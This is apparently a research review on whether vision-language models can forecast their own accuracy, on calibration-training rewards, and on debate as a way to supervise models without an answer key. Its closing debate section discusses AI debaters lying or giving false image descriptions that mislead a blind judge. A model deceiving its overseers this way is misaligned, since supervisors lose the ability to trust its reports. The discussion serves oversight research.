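Whether a model knows its own weaknesses or only what is hard for all models matters to anyone deciding which tasks to give it. That decision requires a forecast of the model's performance on a whole kind of task, and its confidence in single answers comes too late to help. Kim and Moon (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, tested such forecasts in November and separated what a model knows about itself from what it knows about models in general.

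### Forecasts before the first question

Kim and Moon sorted 12,855 questions from 19 benchmarks into 13 kinds of visual task, such as counting, reading text, visual maths and finding small details in large photographs. They tested 27 open models of 2 to 31 billion parameters and six commercial ones: OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra; Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5; and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. They turned reasoning off or down to its lowest setting where they could.

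Before a model answered any of these questions, the researchers described one kind of task to it in a sentence and showed it two examples with their images. They then asked how many of 100 new questions of that kind it would get right, and averaged its replies to three wordings of the question. They scored the forecasts on 11 of the 13 kinds, because the other two didn't rank the models reliably. They also left out one open model that often ignored the reply format.

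The other 26 open models forecast 84% on average and reached 72%. The strongest commercial models underestimated their scores, Gemini 3.8 Flash by 12 points and Claude Sonnet 5.5 by 18.

A model can forecast its overall accuracy well and still be wrong about individual tasks. GPT-6.1 Terra forecast 86% accuracy overall and scored 87%. But its lowest forecast was for finding small details in large photographs, where it scored 94%, one of its best results.

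### Which of two tasks is harder?

Comparing tasks in pairs removes the effect of a model's general optimism or pessimism. A forecast gets a pair right if the model is less accurate on the task with the lower forecast. Kim and Moon used 21 pairs and gave more weight to those with a larger gap in accuracy. As a standard, they ordered the same tasks by the average accuracy of the other open models, which contains no information about the model under test:

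| Way of picking the harder task | Correct, open models |
|---|---|
| Other models' average accuracy | 94% |
| The model's own forecasts | 52% |
| Asking the model which of the two tasks it would do better on | 42% |

None of the 26 open models matched the other models' average, and the more accurate ones did no better than the rest. Among the commercial models, only Claude Haiku 5.5 beat that average, 85% to 70%. When asked directly, it chose correctly only 49% of the time.

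The direct choices partly reflect the order of the tasks in the prompt, since 67% of them named whichever task came first. The examples may also have misled the models. One of the two examples for "college-level" questions asked which letter in a picture stands for oxygen. GLM-4.6V-Flash, a typical open model in the study, forecast 88% accuracy on college-level questions and scored 57%. But with other examples, the forecasts were still right about which task was harder only 58% to 68% of the time.

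The models' forecasts for "a typical vision-language model" picked the task that was harder for the model making the forecast in 59% of pairs, compared with 52% for forecasts about themselves. The models seem to have a little information about what is hard in general but fail to apply it to themselves.

### Removing the shared difficulty

A model could pass the pairs test even if its forecasts reflected only what is hard for all models. Kim and Moon looked for self-knowledge by checking whether a model's forecasts are unusually high where it does unusually well and unusually low where it does unusually badly.

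They first fit a straight line that predicts a model's accuracy on each kind of task from the other models' average. The distance between the model's actual accuracy and the line is called the residual. They then do the same for the model's forecasts. These are four of the 11 tasks for GLM-4.6V-Flash:

| Task | Other models' accuracy | Own accuracy | Residual | Own forecast | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
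| Small details in large photographs | 66% | 76% | +8 | 82% | −4 |
| Reading text | 72% | 81% | +6 | 98% | +13 |
| Spatial relations | 86% | 88% | −4 | 80% | −3 |
| Visual maths | 57% | 52% | −5 | 82% | −6 |

For small details, the line predicts an accuracy of about 68%, and the model reached 76%, a residual of +8 points. The line for its forecasts predicts about 86%, and the model forecast 82%, a residual of −4 points. The model was unusually good at this task, but its forecast was slightly lower than the line predicts.

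The partial correlation is the correlation between the two sets of residuals. It is 1 if the forecasts rise and fall exactly with the model's particular strengths, and 0 if they only follow what is hard for all models. GLM-4.6V-Flash scores +0.33 over all 11 tasks, but without the text-reading task its score would be close to zero.

Results for single models are therefore fragile, and the average over the 26 open models is more informative. That average was +0.12 (95% interval −0.03 to +0.28). When Kim and Moon replaced each model's forecasts with those other models had made about themselves, the average was −0.01, a difference just short of statistical significance. With other sets of examples, the average for the models' own forecasts dropped to between +0.02 and +0.05, so the forecasts show little sign of self-knowledge.

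The models missed even the main pattern in their strengths. On average, they forecast 7 points higher accuracy on reasoning tasks, such as visual maths, than on perception tasks, such as counting. They were actually 10 points more accurate on the perception tasks.

### More objects and more blur

Kim and Moon also asked models to forecast their accuracy as conditions worsened. They showed the model three examples at one level of difficulty and asked it to predict its accuracy on 100 such questions. They then compared the predicted drop in accuracy with the actual drop.

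All 27 open models underestimated the effect of having more objects to count. For 22 of them, the forecast for 21 to 50 objects was within 5 points of the forecast for one to three.

Models made the opposite mistake about blur. Of the 25 tested, 24 predicted that their accuracy would fall, but 23 overestimated the drop, often predicting 0% accuracy. Guessing alone keeps accuracy on multiple-choice questions well above 0%, so part of this error may come from failing to account for lucky guesses rather than from misjudging how much a blurred image shows.

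In the fog tests, by contrast, several small models hardly lowered their stated confidence. Those models were rating an answer they had just given, whereas the models here saw a set of blurred examples and forecast a score for the whole group. A model may recognise that blurred pictures are hard without applying this to an answer it has just given, but the two studies differ in too many ways to establish this.

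In every condition, the average drop in accuracy among the other models predicted nearly every model's drop better than the model's own forecast did. On blur, compression, occlusion and noise, the forecasts of the best commercial models, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.5, were only 2 and 3 points further from the actual drop than the other models' average was, compared with 15 points for the open models. On crowded pictures, Claude Sonnet 5.5's accuracy fell far less than other models' did, so its own forecast was much more accurate than their average.

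### The same question in text models

In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (May 2026) asked 20 text models to predict, yes or no, whether they could answer each question in six benchmarks before trying it. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which ones were hard and differed mainly in how readily they said yes. In signal detection terms, they used much the same evidence with different criteria.

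The next test compared the models two at a time. If Claude says it can answer a question and Gemini says it can't, Claude should be more likely to get it right. A rank correlation measuring this pattern, where 0 means no relationship, averaged only 0.037 on a set of factual questions and vanished between models of similar accuracy.

On one maths benchmark, an apparent exception at 0.072, the models trained to reason were solving the problems before saying whether they could. The result therefore doesn't show what a model knows before it tries.

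The average of all the models' judgments usually predicted a model's success better than that model's own judgments did. On factual questions, Claude 3 Haiku's own judgments, sampled 20 times each, predicted its success with an AUROC of 0.62, while the average across all the models scored 0.75. The average predicted better in six of seven such comparisons and practically tied in the other.

On the factual questions, the models' estimates of difficulty had a correlation of 0.59 with actual difficulty overall, but only 0.23 on questions that divided the models. Much of the overall correlation came from very easy and very hard questions, on which the models agreed.

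A model could also hold finer information than its yes-or-no replies convey. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, therefore looked at hidden states. They trained one probe on Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states to predict whether Llama would answer a question correctly, and another to make the same prediction from a different model's hidden states on that question. They repeated this for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. If a model has private information about its upcoming answer, the probe on its own hidden states should do better.

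On complete test sets, it had no consistent advantage. However, any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems. A probe that detects whether Gemma will succeed can therefore predict Llama's success fairly well without any information from inside Llama.

To remove this overlap, Ashuach and colleagues scored the probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. The probes on a model's own states then had a small advantage on factual questions, roughly 0.02 to 0.03 in AUROC, but none in maths. This makes sense if success on a factual question depends on what each model has memorised, while the difficulty of a maths problem depends mostly on the problem itself.

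The advantage is modest evidence of self-knowledge. The published figures imply that a model's own probe scored only about 0.50 to 0.57 on the disputed factual questions. Selecting disputed questions also puts the other model's probe at a disadvantage, because if it has partly learned to detect its own model's success, that signal is misleading on these questions.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, found the same pattern in forecasts of behaviour, such as how often a model would abandon a right answer when a user objected. They showed 12 models the exact test questions. A model's behaviour correlated at 0.24 with its forecasts about itself and at 0.28 with its forecasts about "capable AI agents in general".

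They also point out that a model's failure to recognize its own particular weaknesses means little if it has hardly any that other models don't share. In their test of accuracy across academic subjects, only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to individual models.

In Kim and Moon's visual tasks, the published shares imply a figure of about 30%, excluding each model's overall accuracy. The visual models had more weaknesses of their own to detect, so their failure to detect them is more informative.

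### A signal in the answers

Kim and Moon then let the models start work. Each model answered five questions of each kind, and the researchers averaged the probability it gave to its own answers. Nobody marked the answers, so this method needs no answer key. They scored this signal by partial correlation, like the forecasts:

| Signal | Average partial correlation, open models |
|---|---|
| Forecast before answering | +0.12 |
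| Confidence stated after answering | +0.13 |
| Answer probability, five questions per kind | +0.26 |
| Answer probability, all questions | +0.36 |
| Other models' answer probability | −0.01 |

With five questions per kind, the score was above zero for 23 of the 26 open models. The two commercial models with available answer probabilities showed the same contrast. GPT-6 Luna scored +0.46 with five questions and −0.03 with its forecasts, while GPT-6.1 Terra scored +0.16 and −0.45.

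Answer probability also beat stated confidence in most tests on single answers, but its scores there could partly reflect how hard the questions look. This comparison removes the difficulty that all models share, so the difficulty that remains is specific to the model.

Information about a model's own weaknesses may not exist until the model starts answering. Kim and Moon trained probes on three models' hidden states just before they gave a forecast, and found no model-specific information about kinds of task. Each probe had only about 23 kinds of task to learn from, so it could have missed a weak signal.

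### What models learn from their results

A model could also learn its weaknesses from experience. Kim and Moon added 15 of the model's earlier answers on the same kind of task to the prompt, each marked right or wrong. The average error of the forecasts fell from 22 points to 12. Without the marks, it fell only to 19.

The models used little of the record beyond the score. A line giving the number of correct answers helped as much as the full list, and using the record's success rate as the forecast would have cut the error to 9 points. When the researchers gave a model another model's record and presented it as its own, the forecasts moved towards that record.

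A record covers only the task in question, whereas someone who knows their weaknesses can anticipate them on new tasks. Kim and Moon therefore fine-tuned three models to forecast their own accuracy on some kinds of task and tested them on others. For comparison, they trained each model in the same way on a different model's accuracy:

| Model | Overestimate: untrained | Trained on own results | Trained on another's | Harder task picked: untrained | Trained on own results | Trained on another's |
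|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | +16 | +2 | −8 | 48% | 53% | 61% |
| Gemma-4-31B | +13 | −1 | −9 | 57% | 48% | 63% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | +15 | 0 | +8 | 50% | 68% | 52% |

The overestimates are given in points. Each model learned its general level of accuracy from training on its own results, and this carried over to new tasks. When trained on another model's results, it learned that model's level instead.

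Training didn't teach the models which new tasks would be hard. The other models' average identifies the harder task in 94% to 96% of these pairs of tasks. GLM-4.6V-Flash's partial correlation rose from about 0 to +0.36, but this is weak evidence of self-knowledge because it rose to +0.40 when the model trained on the results of Gemma-4-26B-A4B, which tends to be strong where GLM is weak.

The researchers trained each model on only 21 to 25 kinds of task, using ordinary fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning that rewards calibrated confidence. More data or another method might work better.

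More data did not fully solve the problem in text models. In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition When Trained to Predict Their Own Accuracy*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten text models to predict their own accuracy, using up to about 100,000 questions. On topics left out of training, the correlation between forecast and accuracy was 0.73, compared with 0.04 for the untrained models' stated forecasts. But on scientific and medical questions, the forecasts tracked how consistent a model's answers were more closely than how accurate they were, so a model that reliably picks the same wrong option would forecast high accuracy.

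### Handing questions to a stronger system

Kim and Moon tested what the forecasts are worth in practice. A model had 550 questions, 50 of each kind, and passed them to a stronger system one kind at a time, starting with the kind it expected to do worst on. A score of 0 is as good as a random order, and 1 is the best possible order:

| Order based on | Score |
|---|---|
| Forecasts of the 26 open models | 0.02 |
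| Answer probability, five questions per kind | 0.11 |
| Other models' average accuracy | 0.84 |

The three fine-tuned models rose from an average of 0.10 to 0.59 when trained on their own results, and to 0.49 when trained on another model's results. Answer probability tracks each model's particular weaknesses but does poorly here, because most of the difference in difficulty between tasks is the same for all models.

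For this decision, looking up how other models perform works better than asking the model itself. The same was true for choosing the smallest image that would keep the loss of accuracy within a set limit. The open models' choices were on average 1.6 size or quality levels from the best one, while choices based on other models' results were 0.8 levels away. Training the three models to forecast their accuracy losses reduced their error from 1.7 levels to 1.0, so this skill is easier to teach.

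The hand-off test assumes that the stronger system gets every question right. In practice, the hardest questions may defeat it too. Wang, White and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, describe this for text models with a standard formula from educational testing:

chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

If the weaker model has an ability of 0 and the stronger one an ability of 2, handing over a question has these effects:

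| Difficulty | Weaker model | Stronger model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 95% | 99% | 4 points |
| 1 | 27% | 73% | 46 points |
| 5 | 1% | 5% | 4 points |

In their data, overall accuracy was 6 points lower when the hardest fifth of the questions went to the stronger system than when the next-hardest fifth did. Shared difficulty is still useful here, but the user also has to know where the stronger system starts to fail.

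Knowing how hard a question is for models in general helps much less in choosing between models of similar strength, because it doesn't show which of them can answer it. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested programs that choose one of 20 small text models for each question. On 12% of the questions, at most three of the 20 models were right, and two of the leading programs picked a model that answered correctly on less than a quarter of these.

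Testing models on each kind of task can fill some of this gap. Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, gave 294 questions to 14 models and found 29 that the best model missed but another answered correctly. Assigning one model to each of seven kinds of task recovered 21 of the 29. Lee chose the assignments using the same questions, so the gain on new ones would probably be smaller.

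Other models' results are also a poor guide to a model that differs from the rest. When Kim and Moon turned on reasoning in Qwen3.8-27B, its accuracy in visual maths rose from 78% to 90%. The other models' average results then correctly predicted which of two tasks was harder for Qwen in only 51% of pairs, down from 85%. Qwen's own forecasts were right in 56%.

A user with such a model has to test it, but even a small test is informative. Kim and Moon combined a model's score on 15 marked questions of each kind with the other models' results, and could estimate its accuracy to within 6 points on average. The models' own forecasts from the same 15 questions were off by 12 points.

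## Can training tie stated confidence to what was seen?

Kim and Moon's fine-tuning taught models how accurate they were in general, but not which new tasks would be hard for them. Other researchers train models' confidence in each individual answer. Rescaling a finished model's confidence leaves its answers ranked in the same order from least to most confident, but training changes the model itself, so it could teach the model to be less confident in the answers it gets wrong.

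### A reward for honest confidence

Developers usually train reasoning models with reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a question, a program marks them, and training makes the better ones more likely. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, a lucky guess scores as much as a well-founded answer, and the scoring doesn't penalize overconfidence.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a penalty for confidence that doesn't match the outcome. The model states a confidence q between 0 and 1 along with its answer, and earns:

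reward = a − (q − a)²

Here a is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, which comes from work on weather forecasts in 1950. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
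| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |

The model earns most by stating 60%. In general, if the chance of being right is p, the average reward works out as:

p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero only when q equals p, so the model does best by reporting p as its confidence. That leaves p², which grows with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

Statisticians call a scoring rule "proper" if honest reporting gets the best average score. Squaring the gap between q and a makes the penalty proper. If the penalty were the unsquared gap, a model with a 60% chance of being right would do best by claiming 100%.

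Some proper scoring rules would still make a deliberate error score better than an honest attempt. With a logarithmic penalty in place of the Brier score, an honest attempt with a 50% chance of being right earns −0.19 on average, while an answer the model knows is wrong, given with 0% confidence, earns 0. Under the Brier score, the honest attempt earns 0.25 on average and the deliberate error still earns 0.

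Damani and colleagues tested their reward on Qwen2.5-7B, a text-only model, using factual questions with some of the supporting paragraphs missing. Calibration error was 3 points with their reward and 37 with ordinary reinforcement learning, while accuracy was almost the same (62% and 63%). Type-2 AUROC was 0.69, compared with 0.50 for ordinary reinforcement learning. On six other sets of questions, calibration error was 21 points, compared with 46.

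This reward encourages a VLM to use any information that predicts whether its answer is right, even if that information doesn't come from the image. Suppose a model gets 60% of its answers right and always states 60% confidence. It is perfectly calibrated, with an average penalty of 0.24. Now suppose half the questions are of a kind it gets right 90% of the time, and the other half of a kind it gets right 30% of the time. Stating those numbers instead cuts the average penalty to 0.15, and the model could tell the two kinds apart from the wording of the questions alone.

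### Clean and noisy images in pairs

One way to close this gap is to keep the question the same and change the image. In *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2026) added increasing noise to the parts of images that held the important evidence. Accuracy fell sharply, but confidence stayed almost flat. They then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 1,936 questions, each with a clean image and a noisy copy.

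They compute confidence from the model's token probabilities instead of asking the model to state it. For each token of the reply, they average the negative logarithms of the most likely candidates' probabilities, then average the results over the whole reply, including the reasoning and the answer. The score is higher when one candidate dominates. For example, two candidates at 50% each give 0.69, while candidates at 99% and 1% give 2.3.

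The training reward for confidence has two parts. One grows as confidence on the noisy image falls below confidence on the clean one. The other adds the model's confidence if its answer about the clean image is right and subtracts it if the answer is wrong.

Neither part requires confidence to match accuracy. The first rewards lower confidence on a noisy image even if the model can still read it. The second isn't a proper scoring rule, because a model with a 60% chance of being right gains on average by raising its confidence as far as it can.

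These are the changes in confidence on a set of competition maths problems with pictures. For scale, the paper gives 15.2 as an example of low confidence and 17.3 as an example of high confidence:

| Change to the image | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | −0.32 | −1.39 |
| Occlusion | −0.24 | −1.13 |
| Different viewpoint | +0.09 | −1.29 |
| Mosaic | +0.11 | −0.86 |

Confidence became much more sensitive to image damage but hardly more useful. On noisy images, calibration error fell only from 66 points to 64, and the AUROC stayed at 0.60.

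Cui, Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning*, used similar pairs to train stated confidence. They penalised the model unless its confidence was higher on the clean image than on the damaged copy, by a margin that grew with the damage. They also penalised it unless it was clearly more confident in right answers than in wrong answers to the same question.

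Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, this method cut Qwen2.5-VL-7B's calibration error from 32 points to 27 on clean images and from 34 to 29 on badly damaged ones. Because the gain was the same on both, much of it may be a general drop in overconfidence. The damage also removed little of the information the model needed, since its accuracy after ordinary training was 63% on clean images and 62% on the damaged ones. Much lower confidence on the damaged images would therefore have been unwarranted.

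### One score for seeing, another for reasoning

A single confidence rating mixes doubts about the picture with doubts about the reasoning. Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, therefore train a model to describe the image, reason, answer, and then rate its vision and its reasoning separately from 0 to 10. They convert the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and combine them with the harmonic mean:

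confidence = 2 × v × r / (v + r)

The combined confidence stays close to the lower of visual confidence v and reasoning confidence r. If v is 0.2 and r is 1, the combined confidence is 0.33, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.6.

The Brier score can train the combined confidence because the answer key shows whether the answer is right. Nothing in the training data shows whether the model's description of the image is right, so Xiao and colleagues estimate visual certainty from two measurements:

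1. **Dependence on the image.** They hide a random 80% of the image patches and measure how much the model's probabilities for each word of the description change. A large change suggests that the description comes from the picture and not from what is usual.
2. **Entropy.** They measure how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next words. Low entropy means that it was rarely torn between alternatives.

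visual certainty = log(dependence) − log(entropy)

They rescale this number to between 0 and 1 by comparing it with the numbers for the other descriptions in the same training batch. The model loses reward according to the squared difference between the rescaled number and its stated visual confidence.

The target is a rough guide to whether a description is correct. When Gemini 3 Pro judged 1,500 of Qwen3-VL-4B's descriptions, visual certainty separated correct from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.75. A model that relies on the image but firmly misreads it would get a high target. Because the scale is relative, a target of 0.7 doesn't mean that a description has a 70% chance of being right.

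Xiao and colleagues trained models on 12,000 questions and tested them on 13 benchmarks, most of them about maths and diagrams. The strongest rival method was the reward from Damani and colleagues, retrained on the same data:

| Model | Training | Accuracy | ECE (points) | Type-2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | None added | 52% | 42 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Strongest rival | 70% | 17 | 0.69 |
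| Qwen3-VL-4B | VL-Calibration | 73% | 10 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | None added | 61% | 40 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Strongest rival | 73% | 17 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | VL-Calibration | 76% | 7 | 0.76 |

For the 4-billion-parameter model, asking for two ratings by itself reduced the rival method's calibration error only slightly, from 16.7 points to 16.4. Adding the visual target brought it down to 12, and penalising visually uncertain words more heavily in wrong answers brought it to 10.

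*SAVOR* (Ding, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has the model attach a confidence to each claim about an object, attribute, count or position, and checks the claims against image annotations and text found in the image, where these exist. On hard yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present, InternVL3-8B's calibration error fell from 17.5 points to 8.5, and its AUROC rose from 0.65 to 0.86. Ordinary reinforcement learning made both worse, raising calibration error to 27 points and lowering AUROC to 0.59.

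Most of the improvement in calibration came from rewarding confidence in the whole answer. Without the separate confidence for each claim, the average calibration error was still only 9.6 points. *RL-ARC* (October 2026), a method for language models, also trains on confidence stated both during the reasoning and at the end.

### Does confidence follow the written reasoning?

Yang and colleagues found in their replacement test that Qwen3-VL-4B's stated confidence depended more on its reasoning than on its description of the image. They ran the same test on models trained with VL-Calibration.

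They also tried replacing the answer. The table gives the share of cases in which the probabilities of the model's confidence ratings barely changed, with ranges over four maths benchmarks:

| Part replaced | Qwen3-VL-4B | After VL-Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the image | about 40% | 82–90% |
| Reasoning | 18–23% | 34–48% |
| Answer | 58–72% | 78–89% |

Training seems to have made the model's confidence depend less on its own description, but in the 8-billion-parameter model the share for descriptions rose only from 64–73% to 70–79%.

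The researchers asked another model to write replacement descriptions that differed from the originals but were still consistent with the image and supported the same answer. If both descriptions are sound, they deserve about the same confidence, so a model that checked them carefully could also score 90%.

The two columns also differ in method. The trained model gives two ratings, and the researchers averaged the changes in both. Suppose a new description changes the visual rating by 0.18 on their scale and doesn't change the reasoning rating. The average change is 0.09, which is below their limit of 0.1, so the ratings count as barely changed.

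Unchanged confidence is harder to justify when the answer is replaced, because two different answers can't both be right, though a model could reasonably give two wrong answers the same low confidence. The paper reports that other calibration training methods made confidence somewhat more responsive to such changes, so the loss of sensitivity isn't a general effect of calibration training.

The second test kept the image and answer visible but hid some or all of the description and reasoning from the model when it rated its confidence. Hiding a random 25% to 75% of this text lowered confidence modestly, but hiding all of it raised confidence again. This may be because text full of gaps looks faulty, while an answer without any reasoning doesn't.

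In the third test, the researchers looked for phrases such as "wait" and "let me recheck" in the model's reasoning. At least one appeared in 22.5% of Qwen3-VL-4B's replies and 57.2% of the trained version's. They measured confidence just before each phrase and again after the sentence containing it. Confidence changed by no more than 0.02 in 78.5% of cases for the original model and 49.0% for the trained one, and it did not fall systematically in either.

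A recheck can also confirm an answer, in which case confidence should rise. A better test would separate rechecks that found a mistake from those that didn't.

### Two grounding scores

Yang and colleagues turned the first two tests into scores, which they call Trajectory-Grounding Scores (TGS). The trajectory is the model's description, reasoning and answer:

TGS-self = confidence with its own reasoning visible − confidence with it hidden

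TGS-pair = confidence with a sound version − confidence with a flawed version

Both scores range from −1 to 1. A positive TGS-self means seeing the reasoning raises the model's confidence, and a positive TGS-pair means the model is more confident in the sound version. For TGS-pair, a larger model that had the right answer wrote the sound versions. A smaller model then inserted one error into the description or the reasoning, and a simple rule changed the answer. TGS-pair averages the results for the description, the reasoning and the answer.

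These are averages over ten benchmarks:

| Model | ECE (points) | Type-2 AUROC | TGS-self | TGS-pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 43 | 0.54 | 0.043 | 0.059 |
| Same, after VL-Calibration | 12 | 0.76 | −0.012 | 0.053 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 40 | 0.56 | 0.079 | 0.084 |
| Same, after VL-Calibration | 8 | 0.77 | −0.018 | 0.065 |

VL-Calibration does far better than the original models on the usual measures but worse on both grounding scores. Some of the differences are small. The trained 4-billion-parameter model's TGS-pair is close to the original model's, and its TGS-self isn't distinguishable from zero.

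It is also unclear how high a good score should be. When the error is in the description or the reasoning, the final answer is still correct, so a model that can verify the answer from the image need not lower its confidence in it.

That defence doesn't work for VL-Calibration's visual rating, which is supposed to rate the description itself. When Yang and colleagues inserted a false visual detail into the description, the rating fell only slightly. Some of the errors were hard to find, since another VLM picked out the flawed description in 75.5% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. But a rating trained to reflect the quality of a description should have fallen more.

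The gains in ordinary calibration may not carry over to everyday photographs either. On GQA, a set of questions about real scenes, VL-Calibration made the 4-billion-parameter model slightly worse: its AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.61 and its calibration error rose from 20 points to 22. The larger model's calibration error fell from 34 points to 25, but its AUROC didn't improve.

### Could confidence come straight from the image?

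The model could still see the image in all of these tests, so confidence that doesn't respond to the text could still respond to what the model sees. Similarly, a person who rechecks a photograph before rating an answer would be right to ignore changes to their notes.

Models can rate their confidence without rereading their answers. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) tested this in text models by copying internal activity from a low-confidence reply into a high-confidence one. Stated confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same.

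Xiao and colleagues also have some evidence that the image matters. They removed the images from a set of maths problems and compared average stated confidence:

| Qwen3-VL-4B | With image | Without image |
|---|---|---|
| No added training | 93% | 70% |
| Reward from Damani and colleagues | 94% | 53% |
| VL-Calibration | 83% | 22% |

This drop is large and useful, but it doesn't settle whether the model's stated confidence depends on the image itself. Without an image, the model also writes a different description and reasoning, so its confidence could depend on that text instead. A missing image is also much easier to detect than a misread one.

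A VLM's confidence may even depend on whether it has an image at all, regardless of what the image shows. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) replaced images with written descriptions, which made VLMs severely overconfident. Adding an image that another model had generated from the same description partly restored their calibration, although such an image can't supply details of the original that the description left out.

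Models may also not routinely check their words against the image. In *Seeing Is Not Checking*, Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026) tested ten open reasoning models of 7 to 35 billion parameters in November. They placed one false sentence about the image, such as the wrong colour for a cap, at the start of the model's reasoning. They used only questions that the model could answer correctly without the false sentence.

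On photographs, the models recovered and gave the right answer only 50% of the time, but they were right 94% of the time with a neutral sentence in the same place. When the researchers gave the evidence as text instead of an image, the models recovered 86% of the time, so the difficulty is mostly in checking against an image. Even on questions they had originally answered with a probability above 99%, they recovered only 47.5% of the time.

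Lyu and colleagues measured only answers, so a model could repeat the false claim and then give it a low confidence rating. But their results make it less likely that models consult the image independently when they rate themselves. Fine-tuning on examples of recovery taught models to check, and the skill carried over to a new phrasing of the false sentence. Nobody has yet shown that such training also improves stated confidence.

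### Keeping the text and changing the picture

To decide the matter, a test would need to keep the description, reasoning and answer fixed, change only the image, and ask the model for its confidence again. This is the reverse of the test by Yang and colleagues. *VIGOR* (2026) does something similar for the probability of single tokens. It reruns the model with the same text but no image, and treats a token as probably grounded in the image if its probability drops substantially.

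For stated confidence, smaller changes to the image would be more informative:

| Change to the image, with the text fixed | If confidence rests on sight | If it rests only on the text |
|---|---|---|
| Blur the object in question | Falls | Stays the same |
| Blur an equally large area elsewhere | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| Edit the object so that the answer becomes wrong | Falls sharply | Stays the same |

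If confidence fell equally in the first two cases, it would depend on the presence of blur but not on what the blur hides. To check whether confidence falls by the right amount, researchers could have the model answer from scratch using the same blurred images, then compare the drop in confidence with the drop in accuracy.

They should also repeat the test with only the answer visible. Models tend to rely on what they have written, so a fixed description of the clear image could keep confidence high even if the blur would otherwise lower it. If confidence fell only when the description was hidden, that would mean the model can use the image to judge its answer, but the description it wrote stops it from doing so.

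None of these studies ran this test on stated confidence, and as of early December 2026 there appears to be no published reply to Yang and colleagues.

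## What can a judge learn from a model's report of what it saw?

People who rely on a model usually don't have the answer key that researchers use to test its confidence, and some of them can't see the image either.

Debate is one proposal for supervising a model without an answer key. Two AI models argue for different answers, and a weaker judge, either a person or a smaller model, decides which is right. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018 for supervising systems that are better at a task than their supervisors. They hoped a lie would be harder to defend than the truth against an equally capable opponent.

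A blind judge, who has to decide a debate about a photograph without seeing it, can only compare the debaters' reports, whereas the judge of a debate about a proof can check a disputed step.

### From quoted articles to described pictures

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on nine sets of questions, with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro as both debaters. For three of the sets, the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't. They quoted from it, and a program checked whether each quotation was real. All but the weakest judge did better with these debates than with neither the debate nor the article, but every judge did best when it read the article itself.

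Another set included images, but the judge could see them too, so the study doesn't show how debate works for a judge who can't. On that set, the results of debate were not significantly different from those of letting the judge answer directly.

It does show that relying on a single adviser is risky. When one model chose an answer and argued for it unopposed, the judge was about as likely to agree when the model was wrong as when it was right. With an opponent, judges became much better at rejecting wrong answers and slightly worse at accepting right ones.

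### A judge who sees nothing

*Debating for Better Reasoning* (Adhikari and Lapata, 2025) used a text-only judge with 32 billion parameters, which could not see the images. The debaters were four open VLMs with 7 billion parameters each. The questions came from MME (yes-or-no questions about perception and simple reasoning), MMMU (college-level subjects) and MathVista (maths with pictures).

In this study, each model defended the answer it had given on its own, whereas Kenton and colleagues had assigned the debaters their answers. Two models debated only when their answers differed, which produced about 8,700 debates. Each debater described the image and then argued for two rounds. The judge listed each side's premises, scored them for relevance, plausibility and detail, and compared the best ones with that debater's description of the image.

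The table gives accuracy on the disputed questions. In the middle column, the judge questioned one model without hearing an opponent:

| Model | Model alone | Judge, one adviser | Judge, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-7B-O | 30.7% | 46.5% | 59.3% |
| Molmo-7B-D | 37.7% | 51.7% | 58.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 45.2% | 55.3% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 55.0% | 59.9% | 60.5% |

A judge could get much of the large improvement for the Molmo models by siding with their stronger opponents, so Qwen2.5-VL is the harder test. Debate improved on Qwen2.5-VL's own answers by 5.5 points, but questioning the model without an opponent achieved nearly as much. The judge was also a much larger model trained to reason, so it may have worked out some of the maths itself from the descriptions.

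Better evidence for debate is how often each model persuaded the judge. Without an opponent, three of the four models persuaded the judge far more often than they were right, but in debates their success rate roughly matched their accuracy.

Adhikari and Lapata warn that an eloquent model with a false description can still mislead the judge. Checking a debater's arguments against its own description doesn't prevent this, because the two can be consistent even when the description is false. For example, a debater might report two ears on a rabbit that has four and stick to that throughout.

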